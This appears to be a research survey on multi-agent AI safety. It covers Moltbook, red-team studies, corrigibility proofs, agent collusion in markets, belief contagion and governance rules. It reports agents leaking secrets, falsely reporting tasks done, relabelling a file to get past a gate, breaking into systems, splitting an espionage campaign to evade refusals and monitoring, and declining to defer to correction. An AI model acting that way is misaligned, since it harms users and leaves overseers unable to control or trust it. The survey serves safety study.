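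Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that hostility emerges when agents meet. Hostility to humanity was also rare, at 0.43% of content before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. But Moltbook can't rule out that such hostility could emerge, because nobody recorded which posts people had prompted.

### When people try to mislead agents

A smaller experiment avoids the problem of attribution because researchers prompted the agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents persistent memory, email accounts, a shared chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to trick them.

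The paper describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information, took destructive actions and wasted computing resources. Some accepted a false identity, and others reported finishing a task when they hadn't. One agent refused to give out a private number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to.

The agents' behaviour looks more like misplaced helpfulness than malice. They had trouble working out whose instructions counted and what a harmless-sounding request would reveal. Unsafe practices sometimes passed from one agent to another, which could make these problems worse.

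Agents could also help each other avoid harm. In one case, an agent noticed someone making suspicious requests and warned another agent without being told to. The two then agreed to be more careful. Moltbook's agents were cautious too, though less so, when they downvoted a posted request to run an unknown command.

The researchers were looking for failures and selected notable cases, so the cases can't show how often agents fail or whether warnings are more common than the spread of bad habits. They do show that agents with real tools can cause harm without having a harmful goal, if a person finds a request that leads to it.

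### Agents, people and platform security

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which contained about 1.5 million API keys, the codes that let software act as a particular agent. A person with a key could post under that agent's name. This was the largest documented exposure on the site, and it did not require any agent to misbehave. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the registered agents, an average of 88 each.

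People exploited such weaknesses heavily. Li found that just four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator was running a script. Bot farms may also have operated through separate X accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were none, since almost every linked X account had only one agent, but one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

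Brach and colleagues found that the agents had carelessly posted API keys, passwords and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets on public pages. The researchers' software masked some kind of personal or secret information in 0.47% of text fields. Brach and colleagues don't report how many of the credentials worked or whether anyone used them.

None of these studies measures money lost or accounts taken over, so the share of harm from each cause is unknown. On the available evidence, weak security created the greatest exposure, and a small number of accounts, at least some of them under direct human control, produced much of the spam and hostility. The agents also leaked information themselves and rarely voted against abuse. Better security would have protected the database, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent from posting its owner's password.

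## Does making each agent safe make the group safe?

Making each agent safer usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a group will behave as well as its members do alone. In one set of tests, teams of agents wrote more harmful business proposals than a single agent running on the same model. With a newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on some tasks but stayed the same on another.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole", though their case is conceptual and includes no experiments. Anderson adds, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that a group can lack a property that all its members have, such as willingness to accept correction, and can have a dangerous ability that none of them has. There is still some logic to the hope that safe agents are enough. If every agent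 refuses to do harm and accepts correction, an outside boundary seems unnecessary, and the agents may even catch each other's mistakes.

### Why safety doesn't simply add up

Suppose each of 100 agents behaves safely on 99% of days, and their failures are independent. If a single failure is enough to do harm, such as one agent posting a shared password, the whole group gets through only 37% of days safely. But if a harmful action needs three particular agents to fail on the same day, the chance is one in a million. The same agents can therefore form a fragile group or a very safe one, depending on how their actions combine. (Copies of one model share blind spots, so the real chance of three failing together would be higher.)

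A group can also do harm when no agent does anything that looks wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. One part of the system split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, and other Claude agents carried them out without being able to see the overall plan. As Anderson explains, this got past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

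### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together.

One analysis starts from an older model with a single agent, which can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent wants what the human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to the human. Acting is worth 0.5 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average if the human approves the action only when it is good, so the agent waits.

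Real people make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. In the model, the human approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

So an agent defers when it is unsure, and stops deferring when it is confident or thinks the human is unreliable.

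Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign under a single manager. Each thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. But if both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows the value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's listed first.

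| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 does slightly better by launching its campaign (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Once both have launched, neither gains by changing its choice alone, although by their own estimates both would have been much better off if both had waited.

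The agents stop deferring because if one waits, the manager can run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The highest mean gain at which agent 1 would still wait therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The shared budget reduces agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain, so it has less reason to defer to the manager.

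The result depends on the agents choosing at the same moment, being unable to communicate, knowing each other's beliefs and receiving the same real payoff. It also depends on the manager knowing what each campaign is worth but sometimes choosing badly. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting.

Communication could matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence systems facing a crisis. Each earns 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it earns 4 and the one that waits earns 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so agents that could reassure each other would have good reason to wait. In the advertising example, a promise to wait is less reassuring because agent 1 gains by breaking it, though only by 0.02.

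Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of the actions together is the sum of their separate values. Giving each campaign its own budget could achieve this. Agrawal and colleagues show that a small departure from this condition can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 raises its estimate to 0.55 and stops waiting. An agent with an estimate of 0.2 would still wait, so the proof shows that deference can fail without showing how often.

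The agents in the proof are also idealised, and they wait for approval only because they expect a better outcome from waiting. An agent that waited regardless of the expected outcome would still wait when other agents were present. The proof is therefore a stronger argument against relying on uncertainty to keep agents corrigible than against training them to defer.

### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

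*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single LLM agent with an organisation of agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics.

Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, an aim Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending that led to a $335 million settlement. In the organisations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing, which made role-playing a less likely explanation for any difference between the organisations and the single agent.

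The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other selected which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI judge scored the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, using criteria from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher. They also refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

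Human raters who didn't know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, giving them 0.72 and organisations 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI judge gave 0.85 and 0.42, so its scores seem to have overstated the gap somewhat.

The transcripts suggest two causes:

- **Narrow jobs.** Managers divided each task, and agents with a small part of it, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole. A single agent had the entire problem in front of it and always discussed ethics explicitly.
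- **Ignored objections.** When some agents raised concerns or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. An organisation could therefore deliver a plan that some of its members had rejected.

Review didn't reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests. Each agent may have assumed that somebody else was responsible for ethics.

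These failures don't come from a lack of central control. The software teams had project managers, and whether the structure was hierarchical or flat made little difference across 90 randomly varied consultancies. The agents split over willingness to do the job, not by model family or label, although excluding the objectors resembles what a faction would do.

The gap was similarly large with Claude Sonnet 4 but didn't appear consistently with GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The tasks are also designed to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how an organisation would behave when the ethical choice is also the profitable one.

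### Groups that know less than their members

A group can also fail to use knowledge that its members have. Anthropic's hidden-profile task, in which four agents discussed two options and then voted, showed how groups converge on wrong answers. Suppose all four agents know the same three facts in favour of option A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of option B. Each agent sees three reasons for A and one for B, but together they have four reasons for B. They can discover this only if they share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

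Most groups running on Claude Mythos 5 managed this, but most groups on other Claude models didn't, even though a single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

More trust between agents can also be dangerous, as another of Anthropic's tests shows. The model being tested made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

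In the hidden-profile task, an agent should listen to a lone dissenter. In the scout test, the lone dissenter may be the liar. Suppose half of all dissenters are honest and half are lying, and an agent believes any dissenter with probability t. It is right with probability

½t + ½(1 − t) = ½,

whatever the value of t. More trust gains as many correct answers from honest dissenters as it loses to liars. The agent can improve only by telling the two apart, for instance by checking claims against other evidence or remembering who was right before.

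Anthropic compares this with human institutions that make trust conditional. For example, a court gives less weight to a witness with something to gain, but still protects a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions. However, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both sharing information and spotting lies. The scout test measures only a single listener's judgement, since the scouts followed a script.

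### How bad behaviour spreads between agents

Agents that behave well at first may also pick up bad behaviour from others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that make an agent pass them on. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief to spread, ranging from love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted another agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly promoted the belief.

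Harmful beliefs generally spread less than harmless ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread much less when the agent that started with them could contact only one teammate.

On Gemini 3 Flash, converted agents often discussed winning over or "purging" those who hadn't joined, even when neither agent in the conversation had started out with the belief. This division hadn't existed among the other five agents at the start, so factions can form around an idea that arrives later as well as along existing divisions.

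To study larger networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and keep only their files between meetings. If each meeting converts a new agent with probability p, a belief tends to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/p others, or more than two at p = 0.5. Some beliefs survived ten such steps, but many changed. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the computer infrastructure the agents ran on.

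Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, and warned agents sometimes talked the agent spreading the idea out of believing it. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread an idea, mostly because they got distracted. Papadopoulos and colleagues found attempts to spread ideas this way on Moltbook, but no sign that any had been very successful. A warning helps only agents whose operators include it, though, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as Haiku 4.5 when the idea was to carry out a particular action.

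A bias can also spread without any agent stating it. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that a meaningless number can make a model favour an unrelated concept. For example, "613" made one small model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to share its love of such a number, and each agent then talked to the next. The word "lion" never appeared in the conversations they analysed, yet the last agent named it about three times as often as the model normally did.

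Talking about any number produced some of that increase. The chosen numbers roughly doubled the last agent's rate on average compared with random numbers, but the effect at the end of the chain was statistically significant for only three of ten animals. In a chain of three agents, the choice of number changed accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by at most 1.8 percentage points, while an openly harmful instruction lowered it by about 15 points.

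The effect is weak so far, and the experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effect still matters because a filter for harmful content would find none. Since the link between a number and a concept is specific to each model, a group of different models should pass on less of the bias.

Bad behaviour can also persist within one agent. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that researchers had set up to be misaligned passed their misalignment on to their own later sessions in 58% of runs.

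Peers also seem to have influenced agents in a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared their methods on a hidden message board. Anderson reports that one agent justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing the same. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that another agent shared a mistaken idea of how the task was scored, and later agents accepted it. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their intentions. It certainly helped them succeed, because they used each other's methods.

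### What better agents can and can't replace

Groups do improve when their individual agents have better dispositions. Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table uses their ethics scores, which run from 0 to 1. The last column adds up their published estimates to compare an organisation using the newer model with a single agent using the older one.

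| Task | Organisation minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Organisation minus single agent, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 organisation minus Opus 4.1 single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.021 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.017 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.071 |

An organisation of newer agents did about as well as one older agent, or better, on every task. On news recommendation, however, the new model improved single agents and organisations equally, so working in a group still made the result worse. In the consultancy, the organisation's lead on the business score shrank from 0.550 to 0.062 as the ethics gap closed, which suggests that much of the earlier lead came from proposals a more careful group wouldn't make.

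Firm dispositions can also withstand pressure from a group. De Marzo and colleagues added 225 agents that always favoured non-renewable energy to a group of 50 that preferred renewable energy. The 50 returned to their original view after the others left, whereas the group that changed its opinion on gender did so permanently. In the mind-virus experiments, researchers put an instruction to spread an idea into Claude Sonnet 4.6's files, and the model deleted it and warned the other agent.

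Agents with good dispositions reduce the need for outside control. An operator has less reason to filter messages between agents that won't pass on harmful instructions, or to referee agents that reliably agree to a truce. But a good disposition can't give an agent information it doesn't have. A subagent that sees one harmless piece of a harmful plan can't object to the rest, so somebody has to examine the whole plan. An agent that has the decisive fact about a job candidate also needs a way to make the other agents consider it.

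An owner can also make only its own agents safe. In Emergence World, Grok agents broke fewer rules in a town shared with other models than in a town of their own, but nobody can count on well-behaved agents having that effect on others. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote almost a third of the early comments. The good behaviour of thousands of other agents did not stop them, but a strictly enforced limit on comments per account would have.

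## Which rules change how a group of agents behaves?

Enforced rules change agents' behaviour more reliably than rules that agents only read, but how much enforcement helps depends on what agents would gain by breaking the rule. A written ban on collusion made almost no difference in one experiment, but in another, a detailed written rule about confidential files prevented every breach. A badly chosen penalty can also backfire by giving agents a reason to sacrifice a member of their own group.

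### Stating a rule, exposing breaches and punishing them

An operator can tell agents a rule, make breaches visible, or attach a consequence to them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition under which a consequence deters an agent that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from a breach, p is the chance that the breach leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of the penalty. Suppose two sellers' agents can each earn 100 more a day by keeping prices high together.

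| What the operator does | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected cost of a breach | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids it in the prompt | 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Also publishes every breach | 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Also fines the breaches it can prove | 20% | 300 | 60 | Yes |
| Also improves its monitoring | 40% | 300 | 120 | No |

Doubling the fine would work as well as doubling the chance of detection.

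The first two rows assume an agent that doesn't care about the rule itself. A model that has learned to follow instructions may give up 100 to obey, so the prompt alone is enough. Publishing breaches can also help without a fine, because it tells agents about harm they didn't know they were causing and lets others refuse to deal with an agent that has cheated. Fines matter most when an agent knows what it is doing and gains from it. Even then, an agent that gains 1,000 from a breach will break the rule and pay the fine.

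### Enforcement cut collusion where a written ban failed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm, and both firms could sell the same two products. The agents couldn't message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

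Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. In the earlier experiment that the researchers replicated, the price was 100 minus half the total output, and a firm spent 40 to make a unit of its stronger product and 50 to make a unit of its weaker one. With these figures, the firms do better if they divide the market.

| | Both firms compete in both products | Each firm sells only its stronger product |
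|---|---|---|
| Output of a firm's stronger product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Output of its weaker product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm 356 more per round, at the customers' expense. A firm could make another 200 in any single round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if both firms consider future rounds.

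In the enforced version, the rules took the form of a public "governance graph", a map of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. It worked as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system published a file with every status, every permitted move and every penalty.
2. In each round, a monitoring program checked the public quantities for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
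3. If the evidence was strong enough, a second program requested a move, for example from "Active" to "Warning".
4. A controller checked that the file allowed the move, applied it and added it to a permanent log.
5. Both firms received a notice about their status, the penalties and how to recover.

The first penalty was a warning, which carried no fine. The next three were fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last was suspension, which stopped a firm's production for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two rounds of healthier competition earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. On a profit of $1,800, the lowest fine is $630, so the expected fine exceeds the gain of $356 if the chance of being fined is above about 56.5%.

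The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far firm specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels under competition. A complete division like the one above scores 4. The researchers ran each version 90 times, with six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
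| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Models responded differently to the written ban, which the average does not show. The ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations.

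The threat of a fine was rarely enough by itself to prevent all breaches. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none of these. The experiment did not test notices without fines, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from making breaches visible.

A more serious problem is that the collusion score relies on the same signs that triggered the fines. Two firms could satisfy the monitor by selling both products and still keep total output low and prices high. The 16% fall in profit doesn't rule this out, since it reflects the fines as well as any extra competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

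In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should generally change agents' payoffs instead of relying on prompts and training. They point to simulations in which models chose blackmail while acknowledging that it broke the rules they had received. These simulations are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone when the stakes are high, but they don't show that instructions usually fail.

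### A precise written rule can be enough

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent at one organisation a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. Sending the file to an outside specialist was worth 10 points, getting approval before sending it was worth 9, and using a colleague was worth between 2 and 10, depending on the run. The file was not allowed to leave the organisation without approval or an authorised removal of its sensitive content.

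The study compared six versions of the rule, with 384 runs each. Two of them used a runtime gate to block forbidden transfers.

| Version | Breaches | Tasks completed without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Gate that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
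| Gate that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The detailed rule closed the obvious loopholes by stating that summarising, translating or relabelling a file doesn't lift the restriction, and it told the agent what to do instead. No agent attempted a breach under this rule. The better gate blocked at least one attempt in each of 51 runs, and in 44 of these the agent went on to finish the task properly.

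The weaker gate failed because it relied on a label that the agent could change. In one run, an agent on DeepSeek V3.2 saw that the gate would block the transfer, relabelled the file and sent it. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 breaches, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole. Enforcement is therefore not always stronger than a written rule, because a gate can fail when agents can change the records it checks.

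Two differences probably explain why a written rule worked in the file experiment but not in the Cournot market. The file rule forbids one recognisable act, whereas firms divide a market through a series of choices that each look like ordinary business, such as producing more of what they make cheaply. Agents also gave up less by obeying. An agent that asked for approval lost one point in ten, while a firm that stopped dividing the market would lose about a fifth of its profit. The file experiment is also narrower, because only one agent made decisions in each run.

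In a second experiment by Abdullah X, each agent in a group of four requested a share of 100 units of computing capacity, and the software capped every request at 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 more often when they knew the cap. Among agents instructed to maximise the group's total benefit, knowing the cap raised these requests from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding an instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what they needed reduced them to zero. The effect is small, but it shows that agents can treat a stated limit as a target.

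### Agents can break a rule by helping each other

Agents can cause harm by being too obliging, but most rules for groups of agents aim to prevent selfishness or sabotage. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate coding tasks in a shared project. Each agent could edit only the files it owned. To change any other file, it had to ask a reviewer, who approved only safe changes.

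The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. The blocked agent couldn't edit the file, but the file's owner could, and often did so as a favour. Owners gained nothing by helping, and the researchers never told them to. On the main benchmark, about half of the favours followed a direct request from the blocked agent, and owners volunteered the rest. These edits broke no access rule but escaped review. At least one favour occurred in 59% of runs on the main benchmark and in 95% of runs on tasks adapted from real open-source projects.

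In some tasks, the obvious change would break software belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. On these tasks, 44% of favours broke that software. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but 25% to 75% for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna. The last four rows come from a separate set of runs in which every task contained a trap.

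| Change to the set-up | Tasks with a favour | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 45% |
| Tell agents to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44% |
| Tell agents to do only their own task | 0% | – |
| Remove the shared channel | 20% | 33% |
| None (trap tasks only) | 77.5% | 44% |
| Penalise harmful favours | 70.5% | 24% |
| Report the files behind earlier failures | 82.5% | 25.5% |
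| Report the exact change behind each failure | 87% | 21% |

The rule against asking each other for help failed although the agents obeyed it. Their requests to the reviewer still appeared in the shared channel, where owners saw them and volunteered, which the rule didn't forbid. Telling agents to do only their own task stopped the volunteering, but then the blocked agents couldn't finish their work until the reviewer came back.

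Making harm visible worked about as well as punishing it, and agents continued to help each other. This makes sense because the owners had nothing to gain from breaking another team's software and hadn't known they were doing it. In the Cournot market, by contrast, firms earn the extra profit by harming customers, so telling firms about the harm gives them no selfish reason to stop.

Owners also stopped doing favours when their workload was heavier, with four turns per task instead of 15. An explicit instruction to help brought the rate back to 87%, so they had still been capable of helping. These figures describe what agents do when the official route stays closed for many tasks in a row, so they don't show how often agents would bypass a reviewer who was available.

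### A penalty can turn agents against each other

Penalties work badly if agents can shift them onto someone else. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) studied games in which three agents with different resources had up to three rounds to fill a common fund. If the fund fell short, a rule determined which agent the game eliminated. Elimination stood for consequences such as shutting an agent down or slowing it. Across seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets, Chen kept the agents, goals and task the same and changed only this rule.

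| Who is eliminated | How Chen expected the rule to fail | Agents eliminated, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | Agents wait for others to pay | 0–41% |
| One agent at random | Paying gives an agent no protection | 9–40% |
| The agent that the group votes out | Agents save their resources and bargain over votes | 8–76% |
| The poorest agent | The others let the poorest go | 15–71% |
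| The richest agent | Agents try not to be the richest instead of filling the fund | 9–58% |

Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents could fill it alone. But under the rule that eliminates the poorest, an agent that gives generously may become the poorest, while one that gives nothing may survive at its expense. Because the penalty depends on an agent's rank in wealth, it can punish the giving that the group needs. The fines in the Cournot market avoided this problem because they depended on what a firm had done.

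Changing only the rule changed the share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Making everyone share the loss was safest on average for six of the seven models, but Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent was at risk. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations.

Chen also tested a prompt that didn't reveal who would lose. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, removing the sentence that named the poorest agent cut that agent's elimination rate from 81% to 22% and raised contributions from 29% to 129% of the target. Chen concludes that naming a victim draws agents' attention to it. But agents also can't plan to shift a loss onto the poorest if they don't know that the poorest will bear it, and the test doesn't separate these two explanations.

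Keeping the rule secret also became less effective over repeated rounds. In three-round games without the sentence, the poorest agent was eliminated 65% of the time, because agents worked out the rule after seeing who went first.

### Agents can write useful rules but may vote down the ones they need

The best-known test of whether agents can manage a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains doubles every month up to that limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons from a full lake each month without depleting it. The agents catch fish, see what everyone took and then talk, but nothing enforces their agreements. Piatti and colleagues also ran equivalent versions with a pasture and a polluted river.

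Most of the 15 models ruined the shared resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, but only 33% when a selfish newcomer joined after three months. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another effective change, a prompt telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The prompt forbade nothing, so part of the problem for these older models was that they failed to foresee the consequences.

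In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents propose laws for the lake as short Python programs. Software tested each proposal, and the group voted on it. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round, so agents couldn't ignore it. Laws could cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven fish per round and dropped out for good if its savings couldn't cover a shortfall.

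The table shows how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, in 40 runs per version on eight models.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too little, and agents reason at length | – | 27.5% |
| Too little, and one agent can pass laws alone | – | 15% |
| Too little, and the group starts with 100 units in a shared reserve | – | 27.5% |

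The improvement with plentiful fish is encouraging but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. The lake could eventually supply only 28 fish per round, exactly enough for four agents. Without a reserve, the group had to lose a member or let someone starve.

Agents often proposed laws that would expel an agent but rarely passed them, partly out of self-interest. Among 2,171 proposals, 35% of catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of laws whose preview named the agent they would expel. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the law would expel another agent and 3% when it would expel themselves.

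How a law was presented also affected whether it passed. In a controlled test, a law that would expel someone passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no effect. Access to the full program didn't close the gap. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore influence the result without changing who may vote.

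Rehm counts a run as a success if nobody starves, even if the group expelled someone. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved removing members. With a shared reserve, ten of the 11 successes kept all five agents, because the group passed laws to share it out. These results therefore don't show that a wiser group would expel members more readily.

### Who can impose a rule?

A fine works only if someone has the power to collect it, and whether anyone does depends on who runs the agents. In their report for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute consider this separately for agents with one operator, agents with several operators under a shared agreement, and agents with no common authority.

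A single operator can watch all its agents, change their instructions, cut off their access or shut them down, but it may lack the incentive to do so. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation usually profits when its agents collude. A rule against collusion therefore has to come from a marketplace or a regulator.

When several organisations share a resource, restraint by one of them isn't enough, because the others' agents can take whatever its agents leave. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared framework to enforce limits, for example by charging for use, setting quotas or automatically slowing everyone down when total use gets too high. To catch collusion, the framework would also have to look for matching price moves across all the sellers, which no single seller can see.

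Even a clear rule can fail when agents deal with other organisations. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only before negotiating, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company can't simply cancel, because the seller is a separate business. A final check before the purchase, or a cooling-off period, would have prevented the loss.

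In open environments, nobody has the authority to issue identities or order a shutdown, which weakens penalties. If a new identity costs an agent 5, it will abandon its old one rather than pay a fine of 300, so the largest effective fine is about 5. An agent with many identities can also have them vouch for each other to build a false reputation. An organisation can restrict its own agents or join others in adopting voluntary standards, but it can't make the worst-behaved agents join.

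Reid and colleagues also warn that agents could gain influence over the reputation systems and tool registries meant to check them. They call this "substrate capture" and say nobody has yet observed it on a large scale.

Deciding how much agents should know about enforcement is difficult. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger automatic limits so that agents can't game them, whereas the governance graph's full schedule of penalties was public. Agents can't respond to a penalty they don't know about, so the penalties need to be public. The exact detection thresholds can stay private, but Chen's repeated games suggest that agents will gradually infer them, so an operator would have to change them from time to time.

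### Rules from outside and rules that agents vote for

Agents that make their own rules can adapt them to local conditions, which is one of the principles Ostrom found in successful commons. Rehm's agents did this reasonably well when fish were plentiful, and most of their successful laws dealt with ordinary matters such as catch limits. A group can pass many rules without obeying them, and nobody checked whether the Claude agents in Emergence World followed theirs.

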